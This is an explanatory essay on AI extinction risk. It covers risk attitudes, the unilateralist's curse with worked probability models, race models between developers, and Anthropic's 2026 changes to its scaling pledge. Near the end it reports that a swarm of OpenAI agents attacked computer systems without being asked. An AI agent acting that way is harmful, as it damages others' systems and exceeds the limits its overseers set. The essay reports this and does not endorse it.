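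Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a simpler rule explains the hiker example: people should not expose others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. They compare the hiker with a doctor who performs a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. The operation seems permissible, but Pettigrew's view appears to forbid it because the patient might be cautious.

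Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether people's attitudes to risk reflect their interests. Suppose Ann and Bob would each prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble that might bring a large benefit or nothing. Each would also prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. An official can give Ann the certain benefit and Bob the 1% chance, or give Ann the gamble and Bob the 2% chance. Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. Yet under either policy there is a 1% chance that one of them gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. An official who does not care which of them gets what has no reason to prefer either policy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that following people's attitudes to risk need not serve their interests.

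Future generations make the question harder, because today's choices affect who will be born and how cautious they will be. A riskier policy might produce cautious people who would have preferred the safer one, while the safer policy might produce bold people who would have preferred the riskier one. In that case, whichever policy officials choose will be wrong by the standards of the people it creates.

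These objections are strongest against a general duty to copy other people's caution. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, so a government might still have to respect its citizens' caution about AI. A private developer represents nobody, but it would expose others to a serious risk of harm, and the simpler rule forbids that without their consent.

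Greater caution can be a reason to do less to prevent extinction. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, points out that most efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. If a miserable future would be worse than extinction, someone who is cautious enough and counts all future lives should prefer humanity to end sooner. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that working directly against the causes of misery, such as permanent totalitarian rule, would be better, and that attempts to hasten extinction could easily cause the suffering they were meant to prevent. A limit on extinction risk alone does not cover permanent oppression under AI, which some people may fear more than death.

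### When people can disagree about the probability and still agree

A difference between two estimates changes the decision only if the limit on acceptable risk lies between them. The skeptics and concerned researchers who debated AI in 2023 ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. If those were the risks of a single decision, both groups would go ahead under Bostrom's now-or-never threshold of 33%, and both would refuse under a limit as strict as Compton's, but they would disagree under Jones's 4.9%.

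Some of the skeptics already thought a 1% risk of extinction was too high to take. People with strict limits on acceptable risk can work with the concerned researchers without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

The skeptics and the concerned group can agree even more easily about measures that make AI safer without giving it up. Such a measure is worthwhile when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *C* is its cost and *d* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of extinction. If we count only the eight billion people alive now and treat the catastrophe as extinction, halving the risk would save 4.8 million expected lives on the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% and 800 million on the concerned group's estimate of 20%. A safety program that did this for a few billion dollars would be well worth it on either estimate, but the case for giving up advanced AI would still depend on which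 estimate was closer to the truth.

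## Why the most optimistic actor ends up deciding

Even if nearly everyone who could build a dangerous technology decides against it, the one who disagrees can still build it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Their 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, shows that harmful projects go ahead too often even when all the actors want only the common good and their judgments are right on average.

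One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction. He assumed others had noticed too and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. The three authors say this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, believing he had overestimated the German threat.

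### Five well-meaning actors and a harmful project

In the model, each of N actors can start the same project. The project's true value to the world is V*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each actor has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and starts the project if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead only if the error is larger than −V*, because only then is the estimate above zero. One actor therefore refuses with probability F(−V*). Nobody starts the project only if all N actors refuse, so the probability that somebody does is

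P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. The chance that a single actor holds back is F(1), or 0.841, so a single actor starts the harmful project 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one starts it is 1 − 0.841⁴, or about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The table also gives results for more harmful projects.

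| Number of actors | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 50% | 8.8% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.67% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90% | 13% |

As more actors join, the chance that at least one of them mistakenly starts a harmful project rises toward certainty, even if each is as careful as before. The only exception is when errors can never be large enough to make the project look good. For twenty actors together to start the harmful project no more often than one actor would alone, each would have to misjudge it less than 1% of the time. A good project is wrongly rejected only if every actor misjudges it, which becomes less likely as actors join. If the project's true value, V*, is 1, all five actors wrongly refuse only about once in 10,000 cases.

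Actors can misjudge even a project that might kill everyone. In the model, the chance of misjudging a project depends on how large its harm is relative to the typical error in estimating it, and errors about extinction are huge. Suppose a perfect reading of the evidence would put the risk at 5%, and every actor would accept at most 1%. If individual estimates typically miss by a factor of ten in either direction, 24% of actors will put the risk below 1% and go ahead. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 75%.

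The number of actors depends on how hard the technology is to build. In July 1945, only one project in the world was ready to test a nuclear bomb, so only one group could misjudge the test. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, considers a much cheaper technology, spraying sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. He thinks most cities could afford it, so at least one would almost certainly start if each city followed its own judgment.

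### The winner's curse and the single veto

Economists call the auction version of this problem the *winner's curse*. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $100 million, and their estimates are right on average but typically miss by $20 million. The highest of the five estimates will average about $123 million. If each company bids its full estimate, the winner will therefore usually have overestimated the field. Adding bidders makes the average of the estimates more accurate, but it also pushes the highest estimate, which determines the winner, further above the true value.

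The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If V* is 1 and each of five actors has a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks the project is 58%. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that the most pessimistic actor decides whenever a policy needs unanimous support. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies this to people who invoke the curse to justify censorship. A review panel whose members can each stop a publication alone will suppress too much, for the same reason that authors acting alone publish too much.

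One commenter on Davis's essay pointed out that people can often get around a veto. For example, when one country vetoes a United Nations action, a coalition may act without the UN's approval. People can also revive a wrongly blocked project later, but they can't reverse an extinction.

If AI developers agreed to stop building, each would have something close to a veto over the pause, since any one of them could end it by building. The developer with the most favorable view of the AI system decides, whether the project is defined as building the system or as maintaining the pause.

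### What an actor can do alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a *principle of conformity* and describe three ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone who wants to serve the common good and could start or block a project alone should be less willing to do so. They should hold back enough that, if everyone in that position did the same, the group would on average start neither too many projects nor too few. Despite its name, the principle does not require anyone to adopt the majority's opinion.

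One way to reduce the most optimistic actor's influence is to share information before deciding. In the model, if five actors pool everything they know and act on their average estimate, they start the harmful project 1.3% of the time instead of 58%. But actors may not know who the others are, and talking can be dangerous. A scientist who has found how to make a virus spread through the air cannot ask every colleague whether to publish without revealing that it can be done. People may also still disagree after long discussion, as the skeptics and concerned researchers did in the 2023 study of AI risk.

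Actors can also correct for this without communicating. Experienced bidders avoid the winner's curse by asking what the object is probably worth if their estimate turns out to be the highest. An actor considering a dangerous project can likewise ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has declined to start it. The actor's decision matters only in that case, because otherwise the project goes ahead anyway.

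Suppose two actors start out thinking V* is as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size of 1. Each then gets an estimate of V* with a typical error of 1. If they could share their estimates, their best guess would be the average of three numbers: the two estimates and their starting point of 0. If they can't, each should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 0.54.

If one actor's estimate is exactly 0.54 and the other actor, using the same threshold, has declined, the other's estimate must be below 0.54 and will average about −0.54. The average of 0, 0.54 and −0.54 is zero, so the first actor should be indifferent between starting the project and declining. With four actors the threshold rises to 1, because three refusals are stronger evidence against the project than one.

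The third way is to defer in action while continuing to disagree. Even an arbitrary rule about whom to defer to removes the bias. If everyone left the decision to the tallest actor, the harmful project would go ahead 16% of the time, the same rate as with a single actor, but nobody would correct the tallest actor's mistakes. The table compares these methods for four actors, when the project is harmful (V* = −1) and when it is good (V* = 1).

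| Method | Someone starts the harmful project | Nobody starts the good project |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above zero | 50% | 0.06% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| All share their information | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The higher threshold prevents most of the harmful starts, but the actors then miss a good project about one time in sixteen.

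Actors can defer to laws and customs that already restrain people from acting alone. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could help makers of biological weapons, after two studies that some people thought could do so. National laws do not solve the problem for projects with worldwide effects, because the country with the most favorable view of a project can allow what the others forbid. Where no institution exists, actors can go ahead only if they expect that a majority of those able to start the project would vote for it.

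People often overestimate how many others agree with them, but published surveys can correct this. An AI developer who puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% can see that half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. This gives the developer good reason to suspect that their estimate is among the most optimistic.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse, An Explanation* advises anyone in a minority to find out why the others have held back. They may know something important, or they may never have considered the project, in which case their inaction is no evidence against it. If an actor cannot ask, the essay recommends estimating how many others could have acted, because the more of them who chose not to, the stronger the warning.

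### Whether rational actors would escape the curse

The 58% figure assumes that actors ignore what they could infer from other people's refusals. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* examines what happens when well-meaning actors take this into account. Suppose 15 scientists could each publish a dangerous discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist privately reaches the right conclusion 75% of the time. If each acts on their own conclusion, someone publishes in 99% of the cases where publication would do harm.

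But a rational scientist would not follow that rule if the others did. With only three scientists, one who favors publication starts with odds of 3 to 1 that it is good. If the other two have stayed silent, each silence divides the odds by three, leaving 1 to 3, or a 25% chance, so the scientist should stay silent too. Yet if everyone always stayed silent, no one could infer anything about the others' opinions from their silence, and a scientist who favored publication should publish.

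The solution is for scientists who favor publication to publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists, each one who favors it should publish about 15% of the time. Someone then publishes in 43% of the harmful cases, and nobody publishes in 18% of the good ones. Adding more scientists hardly changes these figures. If the scientists instead required 70% confidence before publishing, someone would publish in only 12% of the harmful cases, but nobody would publish in 67% of the good ones. A majority vote would do better than either approach, with mistakes in about 2% of cases.

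Rational actors can keep a harmful project from becoming almost certain, but without communication they still make many mistakes. Armstrong proved in 2012 that if identical actors who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the expected result by deviating alone. A well-meaning actor who trusts the others to follow that strategy therefore has no reason to abandon it.

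It is less clear whether people reason this way. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which companies allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. People have done worse in laboratory experiments. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyzes experiments by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. When winning was bad news about the object, people bid 3.78 on average instead of the best bid of about 3.00. When winning was good news, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When winning was neither good nor bad news, they bid 2.03, very close to the best bid of 2.00.

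The participants could evidently calculate a sensible bid, but they did not allow enough for what they would learn by winning. Companies that bid often can learn from their losses. Someone deciding whether to risk extinction gets no such practice, so they are more like the laboratory participants than like these companies.

### Shared errors, different priors and unequal values

The model exaggerates the curse if the actors' errors are correlated. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and test their systems in similar ways. If all five actors made the same error, the chance of a harmful start would fall from 58% to 16%, because five identical judgments carry the same risk as one. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance would be about 41%.

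Shared errors also weaken the remedies. When half the variance is shared, actors who pool their information start the harmful project 9.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the errors are independent. If the whole field has overlooked the same danger, pooling information within the field will not reveal it. Davis calls a bias common to the whole community a different and harder problem than the curse.

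A shared bias toward optimism makes things worse for both a single actor and a group. If everyone overestimates V* by half a unit on average, the chance that a single actor starts the harmful project rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five actors starts it rises from 58% to 84%. A shared bias toward pessimism can offset the curse. If everyone underestimates V* by half a unit on average, the chance for five actors falls from 58% to 29%. But *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out that the chance of a mistake still grows as more actors join, provided that large enough errors remain possible.

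Actors may also have different priors. Suppose one of the five thinks projects of this kind are usually good and starts out expecting a value of 1 instead of 0. That actor goes ahead on any estimate above −1, and so starts the harmful project half the time. The chance that at least one of the five starts it rises to 75%.

The people who choose to build a technology are likely to include some with optimistic priors. The most optimistic actor will also learn less from the others' refusals, because that actor will see them as the caution of people who started out too pessimistic.

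Differences in values can lead to the same outcome as differences in risk estimates. *The Unilateralist’s Curse, An Explanation* describes four organizations that can each release an AI system. In one version, they put the chance that it kills everyone at 90%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and only the last releases it. In another, all four put the chance at 0.1%, but three give great weight to future generations and refuse. The fourth considers extinction only about as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and decides that the benefits are worth the risk.

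In the second version, the fourth organization has made no factual mistake. It can infer from the others' refusals what they value, but it learns nothing new about the danger, so adjusting its estimate as a careful bidder does would not help. Sharing information would change the decision only if it included persuasive arguments about the value of future generations. Going along with the majority's decision would still work, but the organization would need a moral reason to do so, because it could no longer assume that the majority is more likely to be right about the facts.

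It is often hard to tell which of these explanations is correct for a real project. In 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from gene fragments ordered by mail. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) describes the work as a step toward a safer smallpox vaccine, funded by the pharmaceutical company Tonix. Horsepox is related to smallpox, so the same methods might help someone recreate smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. Lewis (2018) asks in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

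To show that it was, one would need evidence that the work did more harm than good in expectation and that other capable teams had held back because they thought so. One would also need to know whether Evans's team underestimated the danger or valued the vaccine more highly. If the main cause was the sponsor's commercial interest, the model does not apply, because it assumes that everyone acts for the common good.

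### The objection from history

Many people whom later generations admire acted against the judgment of their peers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg raise this objection to their own argument with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version of the paper also discusses Galileo, who by the same reasoning should perhaps have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues call such implications "embarrassing for our argumentation".

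*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the point much more strongly. It adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. It also lists forces that already hold people back: a reflex to conform, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. It argues that a general principle of conformity would add to these forces and slow progress. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the essay holds that people already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. It concludes that those who want someone to stop should point to a specific harm.

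Some of these cases do not fit the model. A commenter on the essay noted that Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in the conduct that the Pentagon Papers revealed, so they were poor judges of the common good. The authors replied that the imagined vote could include people outside the government, many of whom would have wanted to see the documents. But Semmelweis and the doctors who rejected his advice all wanted patients to live, and more patients would have died if he had deferred to them.

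Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars deferred so much to authority that the curse brought them closer to the right balance. Only the 2013 version raises the possibility of luck. All the separate decisions to pursue new knowledge may have amounted to one large bet on science, which could have turned out well even if it was unwise.

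These explanations have different implications for anyone deciding now. If people in the past were merely lucky, today's actors should adopt the principle. But if excessive deference is still common, removing the curse without reducing the deference could make decisions worse. In *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) wonders whether people already conform by instinct about enough to offset the curse, in which case trying to conform more would go too far.

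The balance between deferring to others and acting alone probably differs between fields. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, which weakens the pressure to defer. Inside a company, that pressure may still be strong. The 2013 paper warns that conformity can strengthen already powerful groups, such as a criminal cartel that any member could break up by leaving. An employee who reveals a danger that colleagues want to keep quiet also acts alone, and a rule that silenced such people could increase the risk of extinction.

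In a 2016 response, Armstrong accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions already control the unilateralist's curse in most areas. For example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Markets likewise rely on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs fail, but society gains from the few who succeed.

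Armstrong expects the curse to matter when a disaster is unlikely but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when a technology is new. His examples include research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on ordinary safety reviews by colleagues with similar interests. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would meet all three conditions. He argues that past experience is a poor guide in such areas and that people have to rely more on theory.

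### Whether irreversible harm answers the objection

The historical cases mostly involved correctable mistakes. If Galileo had been wrong, later astronomers would have found out, and if Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands. Suppose ten people each try an unpopular idea. Nine fail, each doing 1 unit of harm, and the tenth succeeds, producing 100 units of benefit. Society gains 91 units from letting them all try. But if one of the failures killed everyone, the success could not make up for it. The historical cases therefore support letting people act alone when failure does little harm, but much less so when failure could mean extinction.

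The record of past projects also favors bold action, because if any project had killed everyone, no one would be left to consult the record. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* wrote that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't". Another replied that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions. A third answered that if one person had not invented the machine gun, someone else would have soon after, whereas some new inventions could permanently decide humanity's future. That difference is real, but it shows only that new technologies could be exceptions, so each one still needs its own assessment.

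Irreversibility also makes the curse worse over time, because actors who refuse a project can change their minds later, but nobody can undo an irreversible project once it starts. Suppose the five actors in the model reconsider the harmful project once a year with fresh, independent estimates. One sufficiently optimistic estimate in any year is enough to start it, so the chance that someone does so within three years is 1 − 0.841¹⁵, or about 93%. The chance would be lower in practice because real estimates change less from year to year.

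Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, such as deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented. An actor should count these losses when estimating V*, and they can make the project worth starting. But the actor still needs to allow for its own optimism, since people can overestimate the losses from waiting as easily as they can underestimate the danger.

A rule of extra caution for irreversible harm also needs a test for when it applies. If one person's fear of extinction were enough, the most pessimistic person could veto every new technology, and this opposite curse would block many good ones. The rule could instead apply when a substantial share of informed people, including some who favor the project, agree that extinction is a realistic possibility, one of Gardiner's conditions for precaution. Particle colliders would probably not meet that test.

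Advanced AI does meet it. It also easily meets the demand for a specific harm, because researchers have described in detail how AI might kill everyone. The developers disagree about how likely those scenarios are, and the one with the lowest estimate has the most reason to ask whether the others have seen something it missed.

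## How competition and private gain reduce caution

The unilateralist's curse affects people who want the best for everyone but misjudge the danger. A developer who mainly wants to get rich or beat a rival can judge the danger correctly and go ahead anyway.

### A large share of the gain, a tiny share of the loss

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to outsiders. For example, a factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves money while people downstream fall ill. AI developers who cause extinction would die too, but their share of the loss is tiny. If 5,000 people own and run a company, they are one in 1.6 million of the people whose lives they put at risk.

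Suppose the benefit of an AI system to humanity is 1/99 of the loss from extinction, so that it is worth building only if the risk is below 1%. If the 5,000 receive 5% of the benefit and care only about themselves, their own limit is

0.05 / (0.05 + 99/1,600,000) = 99.9%.

Hardly anyone is that selfish, and extra money matters less to people who are already rich. But even if the 5,000 cared a thousandth as much about everyone else's gains and losses as about their own, they would still accept a risk of up to 34%.

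Selfish developers also ignore the benefits to other people, which can make them too reluctant to build a safe and useful product. In this example, though, the losses they ignore outweigh the benefits they ignore once the risk of extinction passes about 1%.

The private gains from AI are already very large. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

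### Why damages cannot correct the imbalance

Courts normally make whoever harms others pay for it, which gives a company that expects to pay in full a financial reason to be careful. The risk of extinction doesn't give it that reason, because nobody would be left afterward to sue or to pay.

Damages stop working as a deterrent long before that point. If a disaster killed a million people and a court valued each life at the usual $10 million, the bill would be $10 trillion, almost seven times Anthropic's value when it went public. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so beyond a certain size a worse disaster costs them nothing extra.

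A court could try to charge for the extinction risk in advance by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents. Suppose a company's project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. At $10 million per life, the expected loss from extinction is $800 trillion. To make the company take that loss into account, the court would have to award $8,000 trillion after the smaller accident, which nobody could pay.

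Lawsuits over smaller accidents can still discourage carelessness that might later lead to a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation because he does not think liability is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on this, though he criticizes much else in Amodei's strategy.

### A race in which safety costs speed

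Competition can make developers less careful even if they fear disaster as much as anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

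A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI has to work for it to matter who built it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

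*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams lower *s* because each is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Greater enmity lowers *s* because losing hurts more.

The table gives the probability of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for different amounts of knowledge.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
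|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when the teams don't know anyone's capability. When all the teams know everyone's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 10%, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

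When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams can then make the race safer. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When skill and enmity are both low, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge, as the last two rows show.

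The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, though not necessarily extinction. It also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to what another does.

### When watching a rival helps

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about information by accounting for how companies respond to each other. The paper opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

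In one model, two companies keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader advances, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does too.

If two racing companies can each see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and then have reason to stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They also race forever if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

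The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can pause and resume AI development while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster is possible only when AI capabilities are ahead of safety. The companies race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself.

Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. If racing carried a constant yearly risk of disaster, it would leave the companies worse off than keeping pace only if that risk exceeded 10% a year. The threshold is this high because the companies count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies would restrain themselves more readily if they also counted harm to others.

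In this model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company that secretly breaks a pause can build a long lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's progress usually increases the danger. The results differ because the 2013 teams can use this information only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while the companies in this model can also use it to make their own restraint depend on their rival's.

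*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that, under some conditions, competitors deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they would lose so much by coming second. If a rival will take the same risk anyway, the catastrophe is equally likely whether a company races or waits, so its size does not affect the company's choice. The prospect of a worse catastrophe encourages restraint only if one company's restraint makes the other's more likely.

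### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Companies that fear AI and build it anyway often argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives a hypothetical example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if any other company in the race does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the risk would rise from 20% to 40%.

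This reasoning is sound if another company is certain to build the system. If the chance of that is *q*, the risk after Anthropic stops is 40% × *q*, so going ahead is safer only if *q* is above 50%. People can easily overestimate *q*. Joseph Rotblat, for example, concluded that he had overestimated the threat of a German bomb.

The argument also assumes that building first removes the danger from rivals, for example because the first system can defend against later ones. If the rival still builds its own system and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%, which is higher than the 40% from the rival alone.

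A third assumption is that the company is safer than its rivals. Every company in a race can believe this about itself, but they cannot all be right. As with the unilateralist's curse, the company that most overrates its own safety will find the argument most convincing.

Joining the race can also change how the others behave. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a company or country that races to stay ahead of a dangerous rival may help create one. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with μ at 2, enmity at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team that is as careful as the other two raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 33%.

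Companies can endanger everyone when each reasons, correctly, that withdrawing alone would change nothing. Suppose five companies could each build a system, and the risk of extinction is 20% whether one of them builds it or all five do. No company can lower the risk by withdrawing while the other four go ahead, but if all five withdrew, the risk would fall to zero.

*Against racing to AGI* describes the usual case for racing as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Two companies in that position would break any pause if they could get away with it. Hassabis and Amodei described a different situation, in which each company would stop if it were sure the others would too. Such companies mainly need reliable evidence that the others will stop. However, it is easy to say you are willing to stop when nobody expects to have to do it.

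### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause, without waiting for its rivals, if its models were about to reach certain levels of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a public post. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold, for example in biology, and this weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, since a RAND report had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

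The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses the replaceability argument. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

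Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change in the pledge but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also welcomed the company's new public risk reports.

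They still saw costs. An actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks and might now weaken theirs. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped trusting any AI company's safety commitments.

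The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it can too.

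The first commitment resembles the strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the leading company pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. But neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the race model predicts the least caution. For cases outside the two commitments, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

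### The statement and the six-week delay

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that the whole industry should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He called for limits on the pace of progress, coordinated first among companies in democracies and then internationally. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which would help rivals check whether it was keeping its promises.

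In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and about to sell shares. Amodei may be sincere and still have an interest in rules that suit the leading company.

On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work at the center, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster technological progress, so people could sign without thinking the risk was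 high.

The charge of racing is hard to dismiss, since Amodei himself acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" does not fit the February change, which the company announced and explained publicly.

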